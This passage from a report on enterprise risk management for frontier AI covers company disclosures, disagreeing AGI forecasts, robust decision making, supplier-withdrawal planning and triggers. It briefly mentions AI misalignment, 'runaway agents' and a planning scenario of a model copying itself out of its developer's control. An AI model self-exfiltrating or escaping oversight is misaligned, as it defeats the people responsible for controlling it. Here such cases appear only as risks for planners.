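The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that matter most, because they were not publicly listed in December 2025. The study excluded governments too. Anthropic's prospectus, which included human extinction among its risk factors, came too late for the study. The main search finished in February, before the Fable 5 order and the attack on Hugging Face, so companies may acknowledge more in their next annual reports.

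Another limitation is that the list of risks describes harms from AI in general and was not designed to describe a particular company's exposure. None of the 24 categories covers a supplier withdrawing a model. The definition of power concentration refers to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality in society, so a bank that warned shareholders about relying on a single AI supplier might not have counted as acknowledging that risk. The zero for power concentration therefore doesn't show that no company disclosed such reliance.

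### Does a lack of control excuse the silence?

A company might say that it left the race between AI developers out of its annual report because it can do nothing about it. This is partly fair, because a brewery, for example, can tell its shareholders little about the race that they could not read in a newspaper, and an annual report that listed every danger would not be useful.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks of harm to other people. This explains the pattern better than a lack of control does. Most companies have no more power over criminals than over frontier developers, yet about a third of the largest 100 acknowledged the risk of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 29 percent acknowledged the risk of fraud.

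The excuse also fails for companies that build the technology. Thirteen of the largest 100 develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None acknowledged competitive dynamics, although several are competing to develop AI. The study excluded documents about individual models, where developers may discuss these risks more openly, but investors should not have to search those documents to learn about them.

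It makes sense for organisations that do not control frontier AI to separate the wider danger from its effects on them. If losing one supplier would stop a bank from processing loans, the bank should tell shareholders, regardless of what it can do about the supplier. It need not tell them whether AI companies are becoming too powerful. ISO's guidance that organisations should identify risks whether or not they control the source supports this distinction.

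Saeri and colleagues propose something similar for public reporting. Every large company would report on a few widely shared risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, then on the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those it is responsible for because of its role in AI. The brewery would then not have to report on every risk. But a scheme built on the same 24 risks would still leave out a supplier's withdrawal, so it would need at least one more category.

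### What regulators now tell companies

Nayyar reports that by June 2026 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, had issued an open letter urging companies to return to first principles in managing cyber risk from frontier AI. A few weeks later, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States gave similar advice in a joint statement.

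Also in June, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to companies about geopolitical risk. It warned that relying on critical third parties, often overseas, makes such risks harder to assess and manage. Nayyar applies this warning to AI suppliers, though the passage he quotes refers to third parties in general.

Nayyar welcomes the cyber advice but thinks it is too narrow, because good security does not stop a government from cutting off a supplier. He wants business leaders to follow the politics behind AI regulation as well as the rules. This is realistic for a multinational bank but not for an accounting firm with thirty staff. For a small organisation, the basic cyber advice is probably the better place to start, since it helps against both criminals and a developer's runaway agents.

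Some binding rules also cover AI incidents, though they were not written for them. Saeri and colleagues note that EU financial companies must report major IT incidents to their regulators and American listed companies must publicly describe how they manage cyber risk. A 2022 US law will require many large companies in 16 critical sectors to report cyber incidents, but the government has not yet put it into effect. Outside frontier development, few companies have a confidential channel designed for reporting AI risks.

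These rules mostly cover sudden technical failures. If the regional bank were in the EU, it might have to report a day-long payments outage caused by the withdrawal of a model. The bank could lose far more money if AI gradually put a tenth of the firms it lends to out of business, but it would have no IT incident to report.

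## How can an organisation decide when forecasts disagree?

How many borrowers the regional bank could lose to AI depends partly on how fast the technology improves, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will reach the main milestones. The best-known forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

### Forecasts of different events

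In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. The median forecast among superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, was 2047.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has an earlier date. In July 2026, its median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. By late October, the median had moved to November 2030.

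The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In a later update, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

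| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that an AI on sale outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, which include conversation and robotics | November 2030 | None |
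| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | About 2028 to 2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |

The three groups answered different questions, so averaging their dates would be a mistake. An AI that writes all of a company's software might still be unable to do a loan officer's job.

The two forecasts also depend on different conditions. The median expert in the survey gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Together, these imply an overall chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Drawing a straight line between those points suggests that AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different experts. The AI Futures date for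 the automated coder is also earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, because it assumes that governments and developers don't slow the technology down.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that Metaculus's definition is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other AI abilities, but a system could meet it and still be unable to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The same wording can also produce different dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the Metaculus question for a prediction market, where the average forecast was at one point 2036. An average is more sensitive than a median to a few very late guesses.

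Forecasts from the same source can also conflict. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20 percent chance by 2079, although occupations are made up of tasks. On Metaculus, the median forecast for a "weakly general" AI is September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in early 2030, some ten months before the median date for the ordinary "general AI system". Far fewer people answered the question about the wait, and adding medians is not strictly valid, but a planner could get quite different dates from the same website.

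### How much a forecast depends on its inputs

The AI Futures Project publishes a simple model that shows where its dates come from. "Uplift" is the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. The model treats the extra speed, uplift minus one, as doubling at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

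Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which put the automated coder about 21 months away. But a survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average uplift of 4, and the project calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. Those inputs shorten the forecast to nine months. A study by METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.2 with Kokotajlo's doubling time lengthens the forecast to 33 months. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains, while METR thinks its own figures are too low, so the true uplift may well lie between the two.

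The project now also uses two other methods, one based on the length of tasks that AI can complete and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Recent track records favour the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it surveyed people on how long a software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the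 end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

This is a good reason to plan for early dates, but a weak one to rely on them. Eighteen months of progress on software tasks cannot show when AI will be able to do every office job. Company leaders also have reasons to sound urgent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two or three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

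Predicted timelines have kept getting shorter since then. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. But a forecaster who has moved sharply towards earlier dates may still consider them unlikely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author nearly doubles his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but only to just under 30 percent, and warns that his guesses are unstable.

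80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future. It adds that disagreement does not justify inaction, just as a lack of consensus would not make it sensible to board an aeroplane that 30 percent of experts thought would explode.

### Why a risk matrix does not help much

Many companies would put "AI disruption" on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. Staff choose a band for each, such as "medium" or "high", and managers judge how urgent the risk is by the colour of the resulting cell.

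Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the bank counts any annual likelihood from 10 to 50 percent as medium and anything higher as high, and any loss from $1 million to $10 million as medium. It faces two risks:

- Cloned-voice fraud has a 45 percent chance of costing $9 million. The matrix rates it medium for both likelihood and impact, and the expected loss is about $4 million.
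- Wrong answers from the customer-service assistant have a 51 percent chance of costing $1.1 million. The matrix rates them high for likelihood and medium for impact, and the expected loss is about $0.6 million.

The bank would therefore deal with the wrong answers first, even though it expects to lose seven times as much from the fraud. Cox found that the errors can be especially bad when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. Managers can then do worse by following the colours than by choosing at random. Many AI risks fit this pattern. A chatbot makes small mistakes every day, while a supplier may withdraw a model only once in several years.

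Finer bands would reduce the ranking errors, but frontier AI causes other problems for the risk matrix. Staff have to choose one likelihood even when they disagree, and the finished matrix doesn't show their disagreement. They also rate each risk separately, although fast AI progress could increase fraud, bad loans and dependence on one supplier at the same time. And they usually rate a risk without comparing the plans for dealing with it, even though the harm can depend on the plan. For example, a month without a model could be a disaster for a company that has automated everything but only a nuisance for one that has kept its staff.

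*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and that fast technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. It also identifies unresolved problems in assessing severity and likelihood. A risk matrix is still a reasonable way to sort routine risks when a company has data on how often they occur, but the company should not use one to decide how far to depend on frontier AI.

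### One decision in three futures

Comparing plans directly works better. Suppose the imaginary insurer is deciding how much of its claims work to automate over the next three years. Here are invented estimates of what each plan would yield, in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Fast progress, steady supply | Fast progress, interrupted supply | Slow progress | Largest regret |
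|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep automation on one supplier | 100 (0) | −60 (90) | 40 (10) | 90 |
| Staged adoption on several suppliers | 80 (20) | 30 (0) | 35 (15) | 20 |
| Minimal adoption | 10 (90) | 20 (10) | 50 (0) | 90 |

If supply is interrupted, for example, the single-supplier plan loses 60 while the best plan yields 30, a regret of 90. Minimal adoption also has a regret of 90 when progress is fast and supply is steady, because it misses most of the gains. Staged adoption is the best plan in only one future, but it is never more than 20 behind the best. A manager who follows the minimax regret rule, which is to keep the largest regret as small as possible, would choose staged adoption.

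A manager who prefers expected value needs probabilities. Suppose fast progress with steady supply has a 50 percent chance, and let *p* be the chance of fast progress with interrupted supply. Slow progress then has a chance of 0.5 − *p*, and the expected yields are:

- single supplier: 50 − 60*p* + 40(0.5 − *p*) = 70 − 100*p*
- staged adoption: 40 + 30*p* + 35(0.5 − *p*) = 57.5 − 5*p*

The two plans have the same expected value when *p* is 12.5 ÷ 95, or about 13 percent. The single-supplier plan is better only if an interruption is less likely than that. A director who puts the chance at 10 percent would choose the single supplier, and one who puts it at 16 percent would choose staged adoption, though neither could easily prove the other wrong.

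The 13 percent figure depends only weakly on the 50 percent chance of fast, steady progress. Whatever the chances of the other two futures, the single-supplier plan has the higher expected value if an interruption is less than about 5 percent likely, and staged adoption does if it is more than about 18 percent likely. So a director who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 could still agree on staged adoption with several suppliers, provided they both think an interruption is more than about 18 percent likely. Discussing suppliers would therefore be more useful to them than discussing AGI.

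The case for minimal adoption depends heavily on slow progress. If the chance of an interruption is 10 percent, minimal adoption beats staged adoption only when slow progress is more than about 75 percent likely.

### Robust decision making, step by step

A robust plan does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, is a method for finding such a plan. It has four main steps.

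To **frame the decision**, the insurer writes down its possible plans, what it cannot control, how it will measure success and how these are connected. Here it has three plans. It cannot control the speed of progress or the length of an interruption. It measures success in dollars and counts any loss as a failure.

**Simulate many futures.** Three futures are too few to show where a plan starts to fail. Let *s* be the speed of progress, from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast), and *m* the number of months without the main supplier. If the interruption in the table lasts eight months, these formulas reproduce its figures:

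- single supplier: 40 + 60*s* − 20*ms*
- staged adoption: 35 + 45*s* − 6.25*ms*

A lost month costs the insurer more when progress is fast, because the insurer has handed over more of its work by then. Combining 11 speeds (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) with 13 lengths of interruption (0 to 12 months) gives 143 futures. A full RDM study may use hundreds or thousands of futures and vary many more factors.

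The single-supplier plan loses money in 46 of the 143 futures, while staged adoption never does. An organisation can then look for conditions that the failures share. The single-supplier plan fails in 39 of the 42 futures in which progress is at least half speed and the interruption lasts at least six months, and those 39 make up 85 percent of its failures. Managers can therefore focus on guarding against the loss of the supplier for half a year or more after they have come to depend on it. The result does not mean that the plan has a 32 percent chance of failing, because nobody has claimed that the 143 futures are equally likely.

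**An organisation can revise a plan and test it again** instead of choosing only from its original list. Suppose the insurer spends $10 million to keep a second supplier tested and ready to take over within three months. Deep automation then yields $90 million with fast progress and steady supply, and $30 million in the other two futures from the table. It no longer loses money in any of the 143 futures, and its largest regret falls from $90 million to $20 million, the same as for staged adoption. If fast progress with steady supply has a 50 percent chance, deep automation has an expected value of $60 million however likely an interruption is, compared with at most $57.5 million for staged adoption.

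The revised plan also has weaknesses, which the next round of testing should look for. The two suppliers might rent computers from the same cloud provider, or one government order might stop both. If the standby failed too, the insurer would lose $10 million more than under the original plan.

Robust decision making (RDM) requires a model that connects plans to results, someone who can run it, and managers who are willing to change the plan. A large insurer can meet these requirements. A thirty-person accounting firm could do something similar in a spreadsheet, but it would learn little from a detailed simulation based on guesses.

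### Three other methods

Adaptive pathways suit decisions that an organisation can take in stages. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, a paper on water management, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) first work out the conditions in which each measure would stop being good enough, then map the measures that could replace it. A flood barrier, for instance, may be sufficient until the sea has risen by a certain amount. Planners monitor the sea level as a signpost and agree in advance on a trigger, the level at which they will start work on the next measure.

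The trigger has to leave enough time to act. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would withdraw its models. If the insurer got the same notice and needed six months to change suppliers, it would have no supplier for about three and a half months, which could cost up to $70 million under the single-supplier plan. It therefore needs either an earlier trigger, such as the start of a dispute between its supplier and the government, or a way to switch within 76 days. Even that earlier trigger might not have helped customers of Claude Fable 5, who lost access on the day of the government's order.

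Adaptive pathways require indicators that give enough warning, and options that will still be available when the trigger is reached. These requirements are easier to meet for sea levels, which change over decades, than for AI, where the Metaculus median moved by almost two years in about three months. Mengesha also warns that false alarms damage trust in a trigger and that missed alarms let harm build up. Without steady funding, monitoring tends to become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

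Assumption-based planning starts with a plan that already exists. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army, and it has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail while it is in use.
3. Choose signposts that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Look for shaping actions that make the assumption more likely to hold.
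5. Prepare hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

The insurer's single-supplier plan assumes that the model will stay available and that former claims staff can return in an emergency. The insurer could protect the first assumption by negotiating a longer notice period (a shaping action) and testing a second model (a hedging, or preparing, action). It could protect the second by keeping a small team that handles claims by hand.

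This method requires only a written plan and people prepared to question it, not simulations or probabilities. The accounting firm could do it in an afternoon. But colleagues often share assumptions that none of them notices, so it helps to invite an outsider.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops meeting a minimum requirement. Suppose the insurer's best estimate of the chance of an interruption is 5 percent, and the chance of fast, steady progress is still 50 percent. If the insurer requires an expected yield of at least $50 million, the single-supplier plan meets this requirement until the chance of an interruption reaches 20 percent, so the estimate can be 15 percentage points too low. Staged adoption meets the requirement however likely an interruption is.

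If the insurer raises its requirement to $60 million, staged adoption can no longer meet it, and the original single-supplier plan meets it only if the chance of an interruption is 10 percent or less. Managers can use this calculation to see how much safety they give up by demanding a higher return. To run it, they need a best estimate, a formula for the result and the minimum result they can accept.

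The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for searching outwards from a single estimate that may be badly wrong. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where experts dispute what that estimate should be. The insurer could repeat the calculation from several estimates, but that would be close to RDM.

### Objections and replies

**The results depend on which futures someone includes.** If the insurer leaves out the interrupted future, the single-supplier plan's largest regret falls from 90 to 10, and that plan becomes the best under minimax regret. Someone who wants to automate could therefore get the answer they want by leaving out interruptions.

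Forecasters face the same difficulty, since they cannot give a probability to an event they have not thought of. A sceptical colleague can at least see what is missing from a list of futures and add it, but no list is complete. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticise AI developers for guarding only against dangers they can identify. They argue that mature industries assume they have missed something important and leave a margin for it. An insurer can do this by keeping cash reserves and staff who can work without AI, because both would help in futures that nobody listed.

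**Adding an option can change which plan minimax regret favours, even if the new option is rejected.** Suppose a director suggests buying a rival that handles claims entirely by hand. This would yield $150 million if progress is slow and lose $50 million in either of the other futures. Its largest regret is $150 million, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But it raises the best possible result under slow progress from $50 million to $150 million, which raises every other plan's regret in that future. The largest regret is now $115 million for staged adoption, $110 million for the original single-supplier plan and $100 million for minimal adoption, so the insurer would switch from staged to minimal adoption.

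This is a flaw in using minimax regret as an automatic rule. Before applying it, the insurer should leave out the purchase if it would never seriously consider making it. The insurer can also judge each option against a fixed standard, such as losing no money in any future, which does not change when an option is added. RDM analysts can use regret to find weaknesses in a plan without basing the decision on it.

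**Worst-case rules can be too cautious.** A manager who looks only at each plan's worst result would choose staged adoption, whose lowest yield is $30 million. But if staged adoption yielded only $9 million during an interruption, the manager would choose minimal adoption, whose lowest yield is $10 million. The insurer would then give up $70 million in the fast, steady future to improve its worst result by $1 million.

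Regret is less vulnerable to this because it counts missed gains as well as losses. With that change, the largest regret from staged adoption would still be 20, compared with 90 for minimal adoption. A strict worst-case rule makes more sense when the worst result would destroy the organisation, since later gains could not make up for it.

**Careful Bayesians can use a range of probabilities when they don't know an exact figure.** Bayesians express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. If the insurer thinks the chance of an interruption is between 5 and 25 percent, and keeps the 50 percent chance of fast, steady progress, the single-supplier plan has an expected yield of $45 million to $65 million. The range for staged adoption is only about $56 million to $57 million. The insurer can see that the single supplier offers a higher possible return and a larger risk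 without using a special method for deep uncertainty.

Bayesian analysis and robust decision making (RDM) often converge in practice, and they differ mainly in the order of the work. A Bayesian starts with the probabilities, while an RDM analyst first finds the probability at which the choice would change and then asks whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower. The RDM order saves time when people disagree about the probability, because they may not need to agree on an exact figure.

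Collman and colleagues, however, argue that sound risk management requires an estimate, "even if that number is itself a guess", so that others can criticise it and its makers can update it. Their argument is aimed at AI developers, who expose the public to danger and should have to show why they think the risk is acceptable. A developer that gave no figures could avoid that question by talking about robustness instead. The argument is weaker for an insurer choosing its suppliers, but the insurer should still write down its range of estimates so that it can later check whether it was right.

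### What organisations have tried, and what remains a proposal

Planners have used these methods mostly for problems with long time horizons and good physical models. RAND helped water agencies in the American West use RDM to plan for drought and climate change. London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses adaptive pathways to decide when to strengthen the city's flood defences. Mangin, Bluck and colleagues (2025), whom Mengesha cites, applied RDM to British state support for nuclear power.

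Such cases show that organisations can carry out the methods, and that planners sometimes find weaknesses they had overlooked. It is hard to tell whether the resulting decisions were better, because nobody can see how the same city or water agency would have fared with an ordinary forecast. Water planners also know far more about how rain fills a reservoir than an insurer knows about how AI progress will affect its claims work.

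The capability thresholds in frontier developers' safety frameworks already work as triggers. Mengesha praises them but finds them too focused on developers' own models, taken one hazard at a time. They don't set out how a developer, a cloud provider and a hospital would respond together if a cyberattack spread between them. A developer can also rewrite its own triggers, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A trigger is more credible if someone else has to approve changes to it.

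Mengesha argues that RDM would suit this problem because organisations that disagree about probabilities can still tell one another what they would do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as AI agents committing crimes on a large scale or a model copying itself out of a developer's control. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

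The comparison could reveal problems that no organisation would find alone. For example, a hundred banks might each plan to move to the same backup developer. Each plan might look robust in the bank's own simulation, but they would all fail together because the developer could not serve every bank at once.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out. The registry could require bonds that organisations would forfeit if they failed to act, or make good plans a condition of government contracts. But an organisation that might lose money by failing to act when its trigger is met also has a reason to set one that will almost never be met. Mengesha thinks a basic version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

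The paper reports no trial of the registry and no RDM simulation of frontier AI, so its case rests on arguments and on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and public health. The AI Futures Project already has a model that could provide part of what a simulation would need. Visitors to its website can change the model's inputs, and the project has used the model to study how limits on computing power would affect progress. But the model forecasts AI capabilities, so an insurer would have to add its own estimates of how those capabilities would affect its business.

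The insurer can test some of those estimates. Its revised plan depends on the standby supplier taking over within three months. It could move a tenth of its claims to that supplier for a week, then count the staff hours the switch takes and the errors that follow.

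## How should enterprise risk management be designed for this?

A standby supplier is useful only if somebody pays for it every year, checks that it still works and has the authority to switch to it. An enterprise risk management (ERM) programme should assign these responsibilities. But many companies run risk management mainly as a set of rules for their own staff, and such rules have little effect on a technology that other people develop.

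Kaplan and Mikes (2012) describe in *Managing Risks* how Tony Hayward promised to put safety first when he became BP's chief executive in 2007. One of his new rules required employees to use lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. A ban on pasting client records into a chatbot is a similar kind of rule, sensible but no help when a supplier disappears.

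Kaplan and Mikes divide risks into three classes, each of which needs different treatment:

- **Preventable risks** arise inside the organisation and bring it no benefit, such as fraud by an employee. Managers should try to eliminate them with rules, controls and audits.
- **Strategy risks** are ones an organisation accepts in return for a gain, as a bank does when it lends. Managers should discuss them openly and reduce both their likelihood and their impact.
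- **External risks** come from events outside the organisation's control, such as earthquakes and changes of government policy. Managers should identify them and limit the damage.

### Where frontier AI fits

Kaplan and Mikes count disruptive technologies as external risks. That is right for the course of AI development, but an organisation still chooses how much AI to use. A single "AI" entry in its risk register would therefore mix all three of their classes of risk. For the imaginary insurer, a careless employee is a preventable risk, the decision to automate claims is a strategy risk, and a government order against its supplier is an external risk.

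These risks also interact, because the insurer's loss from the order depends on how much work it has automated. The insurer should therefore manage its reliance on automation as part of its strategy, even though the order is external.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Infosys, an Indian IT company, feared that rich countries would restrict work visas. It could not control those laws, so it counted how many of its employees held dual citizenship or already had permits to work outside India, and changed its recruitment and retention policies to protect that number. A company that relies on AI could similarly track the share of its essential work that it could continue for a month without its main model.

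Kaplan and Mikes write that companies have no influence over the likelihood of the external events they identify through scenarios and similar exercises. This is nearly true of a single company, but a group of companies can sometimes change a standard or a law. The programme therefore needs some room for trying to shape external events, but most of the budget should go to preparing for them.

### Mapping exposures and sorting responses

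The risk map should start from the organisation's objectives instead of a list of its AI tools. At Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary, for example, the risk team lists the events that could prevent the company from meeting each objective, then fills in a card for each event with its effects, likelihood, early indicators, possible responses and the accountable manager.

The regional bank wants to answer customers within a day, but the withdrawal of a model could prevent that. Cloned voices could trick it into paying the wrong people, and AI's effect on call centres could stop some of its loans from being repaid. The bank should also ask each vendor which developer and cloud provider it uses, since two apparently independent products may run on the same model.

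Employees may know about a weakness but hesitate to mention it. Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, holds workshops in which staff anonymously score each risk's impact, likelihood and existing controls from 1 to 5, then discuss the results. The bank could copy this but should record the spread of scores as well as the average, because an average of 3 could mean that half the staff chose 1 and half chose 5.

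Someone then has to check whether different departments are taking on the same risk. At JP Morgan's private bank, risk managers sometimes told a portfolio manager that three proposed trades all added to the same type of risk, and the manager usually chose to redesign them. Three departments of the regional bank could make the same mistake by each buying a tool that depends on the same developer.

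Once the map is ready, managers can separate preparing actions from shaping actions by asking whether each would still help if the developer and the government did nothing the organisation asked. The answer can change over time. For example, a notice period starts as a request and becomes preparation once it is in the contract.

### Choosing preparing actions

*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) recommends combining "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario, with small investments that an organisation can expand or abandon later. Few preparations make sense in every scenario. For example, money spent on a second supplier is wasted if the first never fails. The practical aim is to find actions that cost little in good futures and help a lot in several bad ones. Five such actions are worth considering for almost any organisation that depends on AI.

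A second supplier protects the organisation against a withdrawal, a price rise or a dispute. Its model should come from a different developer and, if possible, run on a different provider's cloud. The organisation has to keep testing it, because both suppliers' models will change.

**Exit terms** make switching easier. Besides notice, the bank should ask for the right to take its instructions, records and test results with it, and for the vendor's help during the move. These terms do not bind a government, so they protect against fewer events than a second supplier does.

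**A manual fallback** works even if every model is unavailable, but only for a reduced service. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 1,000 enquiries a day, a third of them are urgent, and one employee can answer 60. The bank then needs six trained employees to answer the urgent enquiries. They should handle some enquiries every month so that they don't forget how.

**Staged commitments** limit what the organisation can lose before it knows more. The bank could give its assistant balance enquiries first, then disputed payments, and loan applications only after the standby model has passed the same tests. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applies a related principle to its budgets. According to Kaplan and Mikes, it holds 10 to 20 percent in reserve for a simple extension of an earlier mission and 50 to 75 percent for an entirely new component. Those percentages suit spacecraft, but an AI project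 that is new to the organisation also deserves a larger reserve than a routine upgrade.

**Insurance** compensates for lost money but does not keep customer service running, so it should supplement the other four. Kaplan and Mikes recommend it for external risks because companies cannot cause such events through carelessness. With AI, carelessness can still increase the loss, because an insured company may become too dependent on one supplier. An insurer may therefore ask for a tested fallback before it offers cover, and the buyer should check whether the policy excludes AI.

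### Signposts, triggers and owners

The regional bank might adopt these three triggers, each with its signpost. The thresholds are only illustrations, and another bank would have to set its own.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of the customer-service model | Notice of withdrawal, formal government action against the developer, or an outage of more than 24 hours | Stop giving the assistant new tasks at once; move a fifth of enquiries to the standby model within 10 working days | Head of operations |
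| Cloned-voice fraud | Three attempts in a month, or one loss above $25,000 | By the next working day, require call-backs for payments above $2,000 instead of $10,000, for 90 days | Head of payments |
| Late payments by call centres and translation agencies | Twice the rate for other business loans, two quarters in a row | Within 30 days, review every loan above $250,000 in the group and halve the limit on new unsecured lending | Chief credit officer |

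The third trigger requires two quarters because the number of borrowers is small. If the bank has 40 such borrowers and 2.5 percent of its other business loans are late, two late payers would double the normal rate. Waiting reduces false alarms, but the borrowers may have been losing customers for a year by then. Schoemaker and Phadnis prefer leading indicators, such as rainfall in the mountains, which warns of floods in the valley. The bank could ask these borrowers for their quarterly revenue, which should fall before they miss a payment.

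If the model disappeared without warning, as Claude Fable 5 did, the bank would have to rely on its six trained employees for the first 10 working days.

Each trigger needs one owner who can act without calling a meeting, and a deputy. The board's risk committee should approve any change to the threshold, because a head of operations who is proud of the assistant has a reason to keep raising the threshold.

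Agreeing on the threshold in advance also makes a warning harder to explain away. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain who heard the explosions at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and assumed someone was blasting a new road. Managers who have spent a year automating a department may be as quick to find a harmless explanation for their supplier's dispute with the government.

### Rehearsal and review

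The bank could switch off its assistant for one quiet morning, count the unanswered calls, and check whether the trained staff still have the right passwords. A tabletop discussion costs less, but it is more likely to reveal disagreements over who makes decisions than to reveal missing passwords.

Governments already hold such exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. RAND also ran a "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

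An organisation that depends on others should invite them to its rehearsals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Dallas Strategic Simulation AAR* concludes from joint exercises with businesses that coordination breaks down fastest when people need it most, so they have to practise it. This is the organisers' impression, but the bank can easily test it by asking its vendor to join a rehearsal and seeing who responds.

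Rehearsals can also cover competition. Kaplan and Mikes describe war games in which three or four teams plan what rivals might do over the next year or two, then attack the company's strategy. One team could play a lender that uses AI to approve small business loans in an hour.

Quarterly review is reasonable for frontier AI because the leading model can change about seven times in a year. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes a review every quarter or half-year, covering incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and changes in how much AI systems do by themselves. The organisation should also hold a review after any trigger, while people still remember what went wrong.

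At the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, 15 experts reviewed about 100 signals of outside change each quarter and chose the 20 to 30 most relevant for further debate, according to Schoemaker and Phadnis. The bank could manage with ten signals and an hour. It should keep a place on the list for events that fit none of its scenarios, since these may show that the scenarios are out of date.

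### How to divide the effort

Managers can compare preparing and shaping actions with two break-even rules:

- A preparing action pays if the event's probability is greater than its cost ÷ the loss it would avoid.
- A shaping action pays if it reduces the probability by more than its cost ÷ the loss from the event.

The costs and probabilities must cover the same period. Suppose a retailer would lose $50 million if its AI supplier failed, and a second supplier costing $1 million a year would reduce that loss by $30 million. The second supplier is worth paying for if the annual chance of a failure is above about 3.3 percent ($1 million divided by $30 million).

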